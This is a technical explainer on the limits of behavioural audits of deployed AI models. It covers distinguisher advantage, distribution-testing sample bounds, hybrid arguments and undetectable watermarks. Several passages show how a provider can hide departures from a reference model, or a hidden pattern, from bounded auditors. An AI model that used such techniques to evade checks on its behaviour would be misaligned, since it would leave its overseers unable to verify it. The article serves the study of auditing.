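# Bounded auditors: when tests of a deployed AI model's behaviour can and cannot detect a departure from a reference

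## What does it mean that an auditor cannot tell two models apart?

A behavioural audit of an AI model checks whether the model that answers users behaves like a reference, which may be published weights, an earlier version, or a file of recorded answers. Auditors can pay for only so many questions and so much computing time, and they see only what the provider shows them. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a task needs, has had a precise account since the early 1980s of what an observer with such limits can tell apart. The account grew out of cryptography, where the observer is an eavesdropper, and its central concept is called computational indistinguishability.

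When a developer publishes a language model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, several companies may run copies and sell access. A company could save money by running a smaller model under the same name, or a copy with coarsely rounded weights, and its customers would see only the text. Researchers have tested commercial services for this kind of substitution. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, compare AI audits with the American car industry, where manufacturers must disclose a vehicle's fuel economy and the Environmental Protection Agency audits the figure from outside. They consider independent checks of developers' claims one of the most basic purposes of an audit.

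The auditor draws prompts x from some distribution D, sends them to the service, and receives answers y. P(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y|x) is the same probability for the deployed model. If the company delivers what it sells, Q equals P. A language model normally picks its words at random, with some words more likely than others, so even an honest service gives different answers to the same prompt, and one odd reply doesn't prove that Q differs from P. The customer wants to know whether the two distributions are the same, but the service gives the auditor only a limited number of samples from Q.

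### Advantage, power and false alarms

A distinguisher T is any procedure that examines a prompt with its answer, or a batch of them, and says yes or no. Let yes mean "this did not come from the reference". The advantage of T is the gap between how often it says yes in the two cases:

Adv(T) = | Pr[T says yes on Q] − Pr[T says yes on P] |

The probabilities are taken over the choice of prompt, the model's random sampling and any coins that T flips. Suppose T outputs yes for every answer longer than 300 words, and that 31% of the reference's answers and 40% of the deployed model's are that long. Then T has advantage 0.09. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) give this definition in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* for the case where the reference is a string of perfectly random bits. The same formula works for any other reference.

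Anyone who has run a statistical test will recognise the two terms. Cen and Alur treat a black-box audit, one in which the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, as a hypothesis test. The evidence is a list of input-output pairs, and they judge a decision rule by two rates: how often it raises an alarm when there is something to find, and how often when there is nothing. These are the power and the false-alarm rate. In the notation above, power is Pr[T says yes on Q] and the false-alarm rate is Pr[T says yes on P], so

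advantage = power − false-alarm rate.

If the difference is negative, swapping yes and no makes it positive. Power equals the false-alarm rate plus the advantage, so a theorem that bounds advantage also bounds an audit's power at a given false-alarm rate. If every test open to an auditor has advantage at most 0.02, and the auditor accepts a false alarm in 5% of honest cases, the audit catches a dishonest service at most 7% of the time. Power alone doesn't show whether a test can tell the models apart. A test that always returns yes has power 1, but its false-alarm rate is also 1, so its advantage is 0. If a fair coin decides whether the auditor faces P or Q, an auditor who follows T guesses right with probability 1/2 + Adv(T)/2, which is 51% for an advantage of 0.02.

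Cen and Alur also consider the opposite presumption, where the provider must convince the auditor that the model complies. This cannot work for exact equality with a reference P, because some Q is always so close to P that the auditor's batch of answers hardly differs between them. A test strict enough to fail every near copy will therefore also fail P itself. At best, a provider can show that Q is within some stated distance of P.

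The natural distance is the one that the best possible test achieves. Drop every limit on computation for a moment and fix a single prompt. The best T says yes exactly on those answers that Q makes likelier than P does, and its advantage is the total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ | P(y) − Q(y) |, summed over all answers y.

The sum is halved because it counts each shift in probability twice. Both distributions sum to 1, so if Q gives some answers more probability than the other distribution does, it gives other answers less by the same total amount. Goldreich's primer *Pseudorandom Generators* (2008) gives the formula and an equivalent form as a maximum over sets of outcomes, and Haitner's lecture slides, also titled *Pseudorandom Generators* (2011), state the same maximum over all algorithms. When prompts vary, the distance between the two distributions of prompt-answer pairs is the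 average of the distances at each prompt, with prompts drawn from D. The distance therefore depends on the auditor's choice of prompts, and a service that departs from the reference only on medical questions is at distance zero if D contains no medical questions.

Total variation distance is the upper limit on any test's advantage, but knowing the formula is not enough to run the test that reaches it. One prompt has more possible hundred-word replies than a computer could list, and the customer does not know Q(y|x) for any of them. A real auditor picks T from a smaller set, the distinguisher class C, which contains every test the auditor could run within the available limits. If no T in C has advantage above ε, then Q is ε-pseudorandom against C, with P as the ideal. The word "pseudorandom" comes from the original case, where P was uniform randomness.

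### Two bits

A toy example shows how far the class can fall short of the ceiling. An auditor asks a service the same yes-or-no question twice. The reference answers each time independently with even odds, so P is two independent fair bits. The deployed service chooses its first answer with even odds and then repeats it, so Q is one fair bit repeated. P gives probability 1/4 to each of the four pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11, while Q gives 1/2 to each of 00 and 11 and zero to the others. The two probabilities differ by 1/4 for every pair, so the total variation distance, which is half the sum of these differences, is 1/2.

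| Test says yes when... | Under P | Under Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first bit is 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| both bits are 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| the bits are equal | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

There are only sixteen deterministic yes-or-no rules for a pair of bits, so all of them are easy to check. The six that ignore at least one bit have advantage 0, and another eight have advantage 1/4. The remaining two compare the bits: one returns yes when they are equal, the other when they differ. Both have advantage 1/2, and no test of any kind can do better on one pair.

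So an auditor who grades each answer on its own finds that P and Q match perfectly, but one who compares two answers can detect the stored reply. Over twenty pairs, checking whether the two answers are equal in every pair always catches Q and raises a false alarm on P less than once in a million times. More data does not help an auditor who reads only one bit from each pair, because those bits are independent fair coin flips under both P and Q.

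The University of Ottawa's *Cryptography Lecture 3* (2026) gives a harder example. One of its samplers outputs eight bits at a time, and the second, third and sixth always add up to an even number. Each bit is fair, and each pair of positions shows all four combinations equally often. The class of all tests that read one or two positions therefore has advantage 0 against this sampler, while the test that adds up the right three bits has advantage 1/2. In the lecture's batch of twenty outputs, the eighth bit is 1 only 30% of the time, which looks like a bias, but another 200 outputs bring the figure to 49%. An auditor who stopped at twenty and reported a biased eighth bit would have been right that the sampler was not uniform, but wrong about why.

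An observer who can't run the best test may still detect a difference with a weaker one. A second sampler from the same lecture ensures that at least two of three particular bits are 1 and leaves the other five random. An observer who doesn't know which three can still count the ones and say yes when more than half of the eight bits are 1. That test has advantage 0.215. Checking the three bits directly would give 1/2, since truly random bits meet the condition half the time.

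These examples also explain why an audit can prove a difference more easily than the absence of one. A single test that tells two models apart proves that they differ. A test that fails to do so rules out only a large advantage for that test, whereas the claim that no test in a class can tell the models apart covers every test in the class, including those nobody has thought of yet. Goldreich makes this complaint about commercial random-number generators, which typically come with a record of having passed some ad hoc set of tests. The record does not mean that a generator will pass a new test or work well in an application nobody has tried.

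If a class of tests is broad enough, a difference that escapes all of them does not matter to the customer. Goldreich argues this for random bits. When the output of a good generator replaces the true coin flips in an efficient program, it is infeasible to find inputs on which the program behaves noticeably differently, because the program together with a check on its output would then distinguish the generator's bits from random ones. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the sorting program quicksort as an example. If quicksort ran measurably longer on the generator's bits, timing it would distinguish them from random bits. The same reasoning applies to the customer's own use of a model. If a support desk resolves noticeably fewer tickets running on Q than on P, then counting resolved tickets is a test with a noticeable advantage. This reassurance covers only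 the uses that the class of tests captures, so an auditor who scored short answers to trivia questions has learned next to nothing about the support desk.

### Randomness relative to an observer

The idea developed within about two years. In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, Goldwasser and Micali (1982) wanted an encryption scheme that leaks not even partial information about a message. Their example was a card game played over the telephone, which is ruined if an eavesdropper learns even the colour of an encrypted card. Suppose some property of the message holds with probability p, where p is at least one half. Anyone can guess that it holds and be right with probability p, without seeing the encrypted text. Goldwasser and Micali say that an adversary has an ε advantage if the adversary's guesses are right with probability greater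 than p + ε, and they call a system secure when no adversary gets such an advantage on any easily computed property. They limit the adversary's computing power throughout, because an adversary with unlimited power could break the code.

In *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits*, Blum and Micali (1984) used a thought experiment to explain when a computed sequence should count as random. A flips a fair coin and B bets on it. If B bets before the toss, B wins half the time. If B bets while the coin is in the air, physics has already settled the outcome, but B still wins half the time. A pocket calculator doesn't help, because the coin lands before B can type. If B has a powerful computer that photographs the coin and works out its speed and momentum, B may win 51% of the time, an advantage of 0.02 as defined above. The coin and the toss are the same in all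 four games. Blum and Micali conclude that whether an event counts as random depends on what kind of computer the observer has and how much computing the observer can do with it.

Blum and Micali's working criterion was the next-bit test, which checks whether an observer who has seen the sequence so far can predict the next bit noticeably better than a coin flip. Yao (1982) proposed a theory of the information that an observer can reach "through a feasible computation". Blum and Micali report that Yao showed a source passes the next-bit test if and only if it passes every statistical test of polynomial size, so this one kind of test can stand in for all of them. They also credit Goldwasser and Micali with earlier definitions for telling apart strings from two sets.

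Goldreich compares this view, which dates from the 1980s, with two older ones. In Shannon's information theory, randomness is missing information, and only the uniform distribution is perfectly random. In Kolmogorov's theory, a string is random if no short program produces it. Both older theories treat randomness as a property of the object, whereas the 1980s view treats it as an effect on an observer. That makes the 1980s view applicable to audits, where the object stays fixed and auditors differ.

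This idea can be extended from strings to systems that answer queries, which brings it closer to language models. An auditor of a model chooses a prompt, reads the answer and uses it to choose the next prompt, whereas a string is fixed before anyone inspects it. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali covered this kind of observer in *How to Construct Random Functions*. They studied functions that look random to anyone who can query them within polynomial time, and pointed out the analogy with the Turing Test. Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023) later defined evaluators of language models in a similar way in *Pseudointelligence*.

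### Fixed limits and asymptotic ones

"Indistinguishable" has two meanings, and an auditor who confuses them will misread the theorems. In the fixed sense, one deployed model is indistinguishable from one reference, for a given class of tests C and a given number ε, if no test in C has advantage above ε.

Cryptographers usually make an asymptotic claim about an infinite sequence of pairs of distributions, one pair for each value of a size parameter n, such as the length of a key. The class consists of all randomised procedures whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n. The advantage of each procedure must be negligible, which means that for every polynomial p it falls below 1/p(n) once n is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n¹⁰ is not, even though 1/n¹⁰ is too small to matter in practice when n is 1,000.

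This version is convenient because it often lets cryptographers leave the number of samples unstated. Goldreich notes that an event of negligible probability keeps a negligible probability after polynomially many repetitions, and that for distributions which efficient programs can sample, a guarantee about one sample carries over to any polynomial number of samples. An auditor has to state the number, because an advantage of 0.01 on a single answer is enough to tell the two models apart with near certainty after a hundred thousand independent answers.

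Asymptotic theorems can show that, in principle, no efficient test can detect certain kinds of departure. But these theorems are about all sufficiently large n, and the customer's service is one model of one size. To draw any conclusion about a particular service, we need specific numbers for the test's running time and advantage.

The two traditions also differ over who has more computing power. Goldberg and colleagues describe a cryptographic regime, in which a generator must fool distinguishers that run for much longer than it does, and a complexity-theoretic regime, in which the generator may use more computation than the distinguishers. A large provider facing a customer with a laptop resembles the complexity-theoretic case. According to Goldreich, allowing the generator more computation potentially makes it easier to design, which would make it easier for a provider to hide a departure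 from the reference.

### The four limits on an auditor

An auditor's distinguisher class depends on four things: computing power, the number of samples, the kind of access, and knowledge of any secrets the provider holds. A claim of indistinguishability has to specify all four, along with the advantage it allows, because changing any of these can reverse the verdict. For example, a complete claim might be that no test can separate this service from the published weights with advantage above 0.05 if the test finishes within a day on one graphics card, reads the text of 2,000 answers to prompts from a stated list, and starts without any of the provider's private keys.

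Goldreich's retelling of the coin game separates computing power from access. His third player has instruments that measure the coin accurately, but he cannot process the readings in time, so he still wins only half his bets. Connecting the instruments to a powerful computer could improve his guesses substantially. An auditor who has a model's full weights but lacks the computing power to run them is in the same position as the third player.

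The number of samples an auditor can draw depends on money and on how many queries the provider allows. Cen and Alur observe that auditors may face a cap on queries because someone with unlimited queries could, in theory, reconstruct the model. Trade secrets also limit the kind of access. Under a California privacy law, for instance, the rules on risk assessments do not require a business to divulge trade secrets. An auditor may see only generated text (sample access), may also see the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next word or word fragment (logit access), or may be free to read and run the weights (code access). Access also includes who picks the prompts. In the two-bit example, auditors who can see only one answer from each pair have no test that works, however many samples they draw.

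People most easily forget the limit that secrets place on an auditor, because ordinary software testing involves none. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long output. Its program can be public because, as Blum and Micali stress, its strength depends only on the secrecy of the seed. If such generators exist, which the University of Ottawa lecture describes as widely believed but unproved, their output looks random to every polynomial-time observer who lacks the seed, as Finzi and colleagues put it. Someone who has the seed can run the program once and compare the result. A provider who chose the seed can therefore make a check that an outside auditor cannot, even if both have the same computer and the same bits.

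## How many samples does an auditor need when computation is free?

An auditor with unlimited computing power can run the best possible test on whatever answers come back, but still has to collect the answers. Suppose the reference P and the deployed model Q are at total variation distance t on a single answer, and the auditor draws m independent answers. No test on the batch has advantage above

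1 − (1 − t)^m.

The proof uses a coupling, which draws from two distributions together so that the draws coincide as often as possible. For each answer y, P and Q share probability min(P(y), Q(y)), and these shared parts add up to 1 − t. With probability 1 − t, we draw one answer from the shared part and give it to both sides. Otherwise, we draw one side's answer from the rest of P and the other's from the rest of Q. Taken separately, the first side's answer then has distribution P and the second's has distribution Q. We repeat this m times independently. The two batches are identical with probability (1 − t)^m, and in that case any test gives the same verdict on both. The probabilities of a yes can therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − t)^m.

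The argument also covers an auditor who picks each prompt after reading the earlier answers, as long as no prompt has a distance above t, because the next prompt is the same for both batches while their answers agree. *Cutoffs for product chains* (2017) gives a general form of this ceiling and also a floor: the best test has advantage at least 1 − (1 − t²)^(m/2). For t = 0.01, the ceiling means that an advantage of 0.9 needs at least 230 answers, while the floor guarantees it only from about 46,000, and the number actually needed can be close to either figure.

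### Two differences of one per cent

Suppose the deployed model inserts a particular advert into 1% of its answers and the reference never does. The auditor collects m answers and reports a departure if any of them contains the advert. This test never raises a false alarm, and its power is 1 − 0.99^m, which equals the ceiling. It detects the departure 90% of the time with 230 answers and 99% of the time with 459.

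The distance is also 0.01 when the reference answers yes to a yes-or-no question 50% of the time and the deployed model 51%. The best test here counts the yeses. With 230 answers, the expected counts differ by 2.3, but chance typically moves the count by 7 or 8, so the best advantage is only about 0.12. With 10,000 answers, the expected counts differ by 100 and chance typically moves the count by 50, so the advantage reaches 0.68. An advantage of 0.9 takes about 27,000 answers.

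Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, proves that single-answer distances alone cannot determine the distance between batches. He compares two cases with the same single-answer distance, which is 0.01 when the batch has 100 samples. If an event has probability 0.01 under one distribution and 0 under the other, the distance between batches is above 0.63, but for coins with biases 0.505 and 0.495 it is at most 0.1.

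Hellinger distance separates the two cases. Its square is

H²(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√P(y) − √Q(y))² = 1 − Σ √(P(y)Q(y)),

though some papers leave out the half. Square roots magnify changes near zero: going from 0 to 0.01 moves the root by 0.1, but going from 0.50 to 0.51 moves it by only 0.007. Hellinger distance also behaves simply when samples accumulate. For m independent answers the last sum is just the single-answer sum raised to the power m. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, use this to place the best advantage between 1 − (1 − H²)^m and √(1 − (1 − H²)^(2m)). For any fixed advantage, the number of samples is therefore proportional to 1/H², up to a constant factor.

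| | Advert: 0 against 0.01 | Coin: 0.50 against 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1/H² | 200 | 20,000 |
| Answers for advantage 0.1 | 11 | about 160 |
| Answers for advantage 0.9 | 230 | about 27,000 |

The third row departs from the hundredfold ratio that 1/H² predicts because, while the advantage is small, it grows in proportion to m for the advert but only to √m for the coin. Avital and colleagues show that Hellinger distance alone does not determine the sample size when the auditor wants only a slight edge over guessing, and they give a formula for the sample size in that case.

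The number of samples also depends on which error the auditor wants to avoid. In the advert case, one sighting is conclusive, so lowering the false-alarm rate requires no extra samples, but cutting the rate of missed detections from 10% to 1% doubles the number needed. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) uses the same kind of pair of distributions to show that swapping their roles can change the number of samples needed.

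### When the auditor doesn't know what to look for

These calculations assume that the auditor knows both P and Q, and so knows to watch for adverts. Normally the auditor knows only the reference, P. Identity testing is the problem of deciding, from samples of Q, whether Q equals a known P or is at a distance of at least ε from it, whatever Q may be.

Suppose the reference P picks uniformly among N = 1,000,000 possible answers, and the deployed model Q picks uniformly from a random half of them. The distance between P and Q is 1/2. An auditor who knew which half Q uses would need only about ten answers, because ten answers from P all fall in that half with probability 1/1,024. Without that knowledge, the auditor has to rely on repeated answers, and ten answers from either model will almost certainly all be different. Two answers match with probability 1/N under P and 2/N under Q. A batch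 of 5,000 answers contains about 12.5 million pairs, so the auditor can expect about 12.5 matching pairs from P and 25 from Q.

Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2016) prove in *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* that counting repeats needs on the order of √N/ε² samples, and that no other test improves on this by more than a constant factor. The √N comes from the birthday problem, since a batch much smaller than √N probably contains no repeats. The ε² enters because a Q at distance ε may raise the probability that two samples match by a factor of only 1 + 4ε², and the test has to distinguish that small increase from random variation in the count.

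A uniform reference is the hardest to test against, up to a constant factor. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite a reduction by Goldreich that turns a test against any known distribution into a test of uniformity. Some references need far fewer samples than others of the same size. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) gives a version of the bound that depends on the particular reference, with its least likely outcomes removed. If a model nearly always gives one of five answers to a prompt, testing it on that prompt takes few samples, even though millions of other answers are possible.

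An auditor who has only recorded answers, or an earlier version of the model that returns only text, faces a harder problem called closeness testing, where both distributions are unknown. Canonne and colleagues give the number of samples required as the larger of √N/ε² and N^(2/3)/ε^(4/3). With a million outcomes and a large ε, that is about ten times as many as identity testing requires.

Both problems require too many samples when each sample is a whole text. A text with only 50 binary choices has 2⁵⁰ possible versions, so √N is 2²⁵, or more than 33 million, before dividing by ε². With 100 binary choices, √N is about 10¹⁵. Real replies are longer and have many more than two options at each word, so no auditor can test whole texts against every possible Q from independent samples. Auditors who can query the model at chosen points inside a text avoid this exponential growth in the number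 of samples.

### Testing chosen features

The random half is hard to detect because it leaves every simple statistic almost unchanged. Any common feature that the auditor chooses in advance, such as an answer longer than 300 words, is about as frequent inside the half as outside it. By contrast, replacing a model with a smaller one will probably change answer lengths, word choice and error rates, because nobody designed the replacement to keep them the same.

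Small shifts in many features add up quickly. Suppose 100 yes-or-no features of an answer each go from 50% to 51%, independently. One answer then carries as much evidence as 100 tosses of a coin whose chance of heads has shifted by the same amount, so about 270 answers provide as much evidence as 27,000 tosses. Features of real text are correlated, so the reduction in sample size is usually smaller.

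An auditor can also settle for less than total variation distance. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, replace it with the largest advantage of any test in a chosen class, which they call fooling distance. For a list of K features fixed before the audit, the calculation is short. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sample averages, says that one feature's observed frequency in m answers strays more than ε/2 from its true value with probability at most 2e^(−mε²/2). The probability that any of the K features strays that far is at most K times larger. So

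m = (2/ε²) ln(2K/δ)

answers keep all K frequencies within ε/2 of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ. The auditor raises an alarm if any observed frequency differs from the reference's by more than ε/2. With a million features, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this takes about 14,000 answers. The number of possible texts doesn't appear in the formula at all.

For infinite classes of tests, Bun and colleagues use the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of outcomes that the tests can divide into yes and no in every possible way. About d/ε² samples are enough. An auditor can therefore test against all circuits up to any fixed polynomial size with only polynomially many samples, whereas testing in total variation distance would require exponentially many. The general procedure has to estimate how often each test in the class outputs yes, which may take an enormous amount of computation,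 but this section assumes that computation is free.

This makes the conclusion weaker, because a pass covers only the chosen tests. A service that departs from the reference only on inputs that audit prompts rarely include will also pass.

### Accepting small differences

An identity test is guaranteed to accept only when Q equals P exactly, and honest services rarely meet that condition. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* that the choice of graphics cards, the grouping of users' requests and other low-level numerical effects can change a model's output distribution while its weights stay the same. With enough samples, an identity test may well fail a provider for using different hardware.

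A tolerant test has two thresholds. It must accept when the distance is at most ε₁ and reject when it is at least ε₂, and it may do either in between. Canonne and colleagues show that the worst-case number of samples, to within a factor of about log N, is

√N/ε₂² + (N/log N) · max(ε₁/ε₂², (ε₁/ε₂²)²).

With ε₁ = 0, only the first term remains. If ε₂ is a fixed constant and ε₁ is half of it, the number of samples needed rises from about √N to about N/log N. For the text with 50 binary choices, that is an increase from 33 million to more than 30 trillion, ignoring constant factors. A small enough tolerance ε₁ doesn't change the order of the number of samples, but with a million outcomes it must be at most 0.001.

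Tolerating small departures takes more samples because a harmless difference can produce more matching pairs than a serious one. Suppose the reference is again uniform over a million answers, and a service returns one stock answer 1% of the time and otherwise follows the reference. The service is only 0.01 from the reference but produces about 100 times as many matching pairs. A service that draws uniformly from a random half of the answers is at distance 0.5 but produces only twice as many. An auditor could notice the stock answer and set it aside, but other differences are harder to spot. To prove their lower bound, Canonne and colleagues construct two families of distributions, one close to the reference and one far from it, with matching low-order moments, so that a batch that is too small looks nearly the same from either family.

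None of this applies to a fixed list of features. The auditor estimates each frequency as before and sets the alarm level halfway between the two thresholds, so the gap ε₂ − ε₁ replaces ε in the formula for m. Accepting shifts of up to 5 percentage points and rejecting shifts of 10 or more still takes about 14,000 answers for a million features. An auditor who wants to allow for hardware noise therefore has a strong reason to test features.

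### References with a compact description

A language model's weights are a short description of a distribution over a vast number of texts, which raises the question of whether an auditor needs fewer samples when the reference has a short description. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar, 2025) studies references that a weighted automaton can describe. A stochastic language is any probability distribution over strings. A weighted automaton is a machine with finitely many states in which each move emits a symbol and carries a weight. The probability of a string is the sum, over all paths that produce it, of the product of the weights along the path.

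For these references, the probability of long strings falls exponentially with length. The auditor computes a length θ such that strings longer than θ have total probability below ε/3 under the reference, discards samples longer than θ, and runs the tolerant test of Canonne and colleagues on the rest. With k = |Σ|^(θ+1), where |Σ| is the number of symbols, the test needs about √k/ε² + k/log k samples.

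The number of samples still grows exponentially with the length of the text. According to Price and colleagues, the Qwen models build text from a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, which are words and word fragments. There are more than 3 × 10¹⁵ strings of three tokens, and for strings of that length the second term alone comes to about 10¹⁴ samples. The compact description lets the auditor calculate the reference's probabilities and choose the cut-off, but the test still has to work for every possible Q on the shorter strings.

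The guarantee is also weaker than Agarwal and colleagues describe. They say the procedure accepts distances below ε and rejects those above 5ε/3, but the tolerant test inside it is guaranteed to accept only distances up to ε/3. A service at distance 0.9ε whose differences all lie in short strings could therefore be accepted or rejected.

In a follow-up, *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) use a weighted automaton to approximate a one-layer transformer, much smaller than those in today's language models, and then apply the same kind of test. They call the exponential dependence on length a fundamental bottleneck. They have not run the method on real transformers.

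Structure in the deployed distribution helps much more. Bun and colleagues show that if P and Q belong to a simple family, such as distributions that a small decision tree can describe, then a limited class of tests captures their total variation distance, and a manageable number of samples is enough. To use this result, an auditor would need grounds for believing that the provider's model belongs to such a family, and text samples alone cannot establish that in general.

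## What can an auditor with limited computing power miss?

An auditor with limited computing power can have enough data to distinguish a deployed system from its reference and still be unable to do so. Suppose a customer asks a service for random keys. The reference returns 256 fair, independent bits each time. The deployed system picks a fresh secret seed of 128 random bits for each answer and stretches it to 256 bits with a pseudorandom generator G, whose program is public. G can output at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, one for each seed. The best test accepts a string if G can output it. This test always accepts answers from the deployed system, and it accepts an answer from the reference with probability at most 2¹²⁸/2²⁵⁶ = 2⁻¹²⁸. The total variation distance between the two systems' answers is therefore at least 1 − 2⁻¹²⁸, and an auditor with unlimited computing power would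 need only one answer.

The obvious way to run this test is to try the seeds one by one. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ seeds a second would need more than ten trillion years to try them all. If it stopped after one second, or about 2⁶⁰ seeds, its advantage would be about 2⁻⁶⁸. Another test might have a larger advantage, but if G is secure, no feasible test has a much larger one. The auditor can then barely detect a difference that is nearly as large as possible.

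### More answers

An auditor who learns too little from one answer can ask for more, but the hybrid argument limits how much that helps. Suppose no computationally feasible test has advantage above ε on one answer, but some feasible test T has advantage above kε on k answers. We can then form k + 1 batches of k answers. The first batch comes entirely from the reference, and each later batch replaces one more reference answer with one from the deployed model, until the last comes entirely from the deployed model. T's probability of outputting yes changes by more than kε between the first batch and the last. There are k steps between them, so at least one step changes it by more than ε.

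The two batches at that step differ in a single position. An auditor can therefore test one unknown answer by putting it in that position, filling the other k − 1 positions with suitable answers, and running T. This new test has advantage above ε, which contradicts the starting assumption. So k answers multiply the advantage by at most k. If every test the auditor has the computing power to run has advantage at most 2⁻⁶⁸ on one answer from G, the advantage on a million answers is at most about 2⁻⁴⁸.

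If a test can detect a departure with advantage 0.01 from one answer, the limit reaches 1 at a hundred answers and rules nothing out. The argument is useful only when the advantage from one answer is extremely small.

The hybrid argument also requires that the new test have answers of both kinds to fill the other positions. *Pseudorandomness* (Vadhan, 2012) gives two ways to supply them. If the class of tests allows advice, meaning data stored in the test beforehand, the test can store the k − 1 answers. Otherwise it has to generate them, which requires an efficient way to sample from both distributions. With G this is easy, because anyone can toss coins, draw new seeds and run the public program. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) studies a similar situation, in which a tester compares a predictor's simulated outcomes with real ones. The hybrid argument works there because the tester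 has stored samples of real outcomes and can query the predictor. An auditor with a file of reference answers and an account with the service has much the same resources.

*Computational Indistinguishability* (Goldreich and Sudan, 1998) shows that, without the condition, some pairs of distributions that no efficient test can separate with one sample are easy to separate with two. Suppose a process too slow for the auditor to repeat produces two strings, and every efficient test treats them almost alike unless it has one of them stored. The reference returns either string with equal probability, and the deployed model always returns the first. The auditor learns almost nothing from one answer, but two answers from the deployed model always match, while two from the reference match only half the time. The hybrid argument fails because a test that has one answer cannot generate a second. An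 auditor who has the first string stored as advice achieves an advantage of 1/2 with a single answer.

The answers must also be independent. If the deployed system used one seed for all its answers, it would return the same 256 bits every time. A provider who wants to keep using one secret needs a pseudorandom function, which takes a secret key and a label and returns a number. To an efficient observer without the key, the numbers for different labels look random and unrelated.

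### Undetectable watermarks

The provider of a language model may want to recognise the model's text later, for instance when a school asks whether a student wrote an essay. It can do this by adding a watermark, which is a hidden pattern in the text. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) constructs a watermark that no efficient test can find without the provider's key, assuming that certain cryptographic functions exist.

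A language model computes only probabilities, and a separate program called the sampler makes the random choices. Christ and colleagues write the text in binary, so the model gives a probability p that the next bit is 1. An ordinary sampler draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if u ≤ p. The watermarking sampler follows the same rule but gets u from a pseudorandom function of the secret key and the position in the text. To anyone without the key, each bit is still 1 with probability p.

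Someone with the key can recompute every u. In watermarked text, ones tend to go with small values of u and zeros with large ones, and in other text there is no connection. The detector scores each bit ln(1/u) if it is 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0, then adds up the scores. Unrelated text averages 1 per bit. Watermarked text averages

1 + ln 2 · H(p),

where H(p) is the entropy of the choice, measured in bits. This comes to about 1.69 when p is 0.5 and 1.33 when p is 0.9. When the model is certain of the next bit, the average is exactly 1 and the bit carries no signal. The detector needs neither the prompt nor the model.

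This simple version fails when an auditor sends the same prompt twice. Because u depends only on the key and the position, both answers are identical, as with the stored reply in the two-bit example. The function therefore needs a separate label for each answer as an additional input. The detector has to recover the label from the text, but writing it there openly would reveal the watermark.

Christ and colleagues solve this by starting each answer with truly random choices. The sampler tracks the empirical entropy, −log₂ of the probability the model gave the text so far. When this reaches a security parameter λ, say 128, the opening text becomes the label and the watermark begins. The detector tries every point where the opening could have ended. An opening with at least 128 bits of empirical entropy had a probability of at most 2⁻¹²⁸, so even among a billion answers the chance that any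 two share a label is below 2⁻⁶⁹. An answer that never reaches 128 bits carries no watermark.

An undetectable watermark must leave predictable answers unchanged. Christ and colleagues prove that if a scheme marks a noticeable share of answers with empirical entropy at most t, an auditor can detect it with a number of queries exponential in t. There are at most 2ᵗ such answers (1,024 for t = 10), and the auditor estimates how often each one occurs. The same method can detect other departures, so a change that escapes every efficient audit on a given prompt must occur among answers with very many possible versions.

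Users can exploit this if a service lets them supply the beginning of an answer. They can request the text one token at a time, using one query per token. Christ and colleagues state as a theorem in the 2024 conference version of their paper that the assembled text then has almost exactly the reference's distribution, whatever undetectable watermark the provider uses.

In the main theorem, only the key is hidden from the auditor, who can query both the reference and the deployed model with any prompts and choose each prompt after reading all the earlier answers. Even so, for any language model, every polynomial-time test has negligible advantage. The proof first replaces the pseudorandom function with a truly random one. As long as no label repeats, every u is then new and independent, so the text has exactly the reference's distribution whatever the auditor asks. Putting the pseudorandom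 function back makes only a negligible difference, because any efficient test that detected the change would distinguish the pseudorandom function from a random one.

The watermark therefore cannot make the text worse in any way that an efficient test without the key could measure. Customers may still care about the power it gives the key-holder. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) uses undetectable watermarks to build a scheme that traces text to individual users, or to groups of users who collude. An auditor who only reads the text cannot confirm that a provider is keeping a promise not to tag its customers' text.

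With unlimited computing power, the auditor could try every key. Christ and colleagues show that this takes a number of queries only polynomial in the length of the key, but exponential running time. Even this auditor cannot detect the watermark if the key is a list of truly random numbers long enough for the provider to use each number only once. The text then has exactly the reference's distribution, and only someone with the list can find the watermark. Cryptography lets the provider use a short key for many answers.

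### Watermarks that shift frequencies

Other watermarks change the distribution itself. A 2023 scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, as described by Christ and colleagues, uses a keyed function of the preceding tokens to make some next tokens more likely. Suppose two words are equally likely to come next and the watermark raises the probability of one to 60%. An auditor who repeats the prompt sees the same shift each time, and about 270 answers give an advantage of 0.9. The auditor needs the reference's probabilities but not the key.

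Some watermarks can be detected by some audits but not others. One that Aaronson outlined in 2022 is undetectable only as long as no two answers share a run of tokens of a certain length, and an auditor who chooses the prompts can break this condition by making the model repeat long passages. A scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues leaves the distribution of any single answer unchanged but creates correlations between answers, so an audit could detect it by comparing answers but not by scoring them separately.

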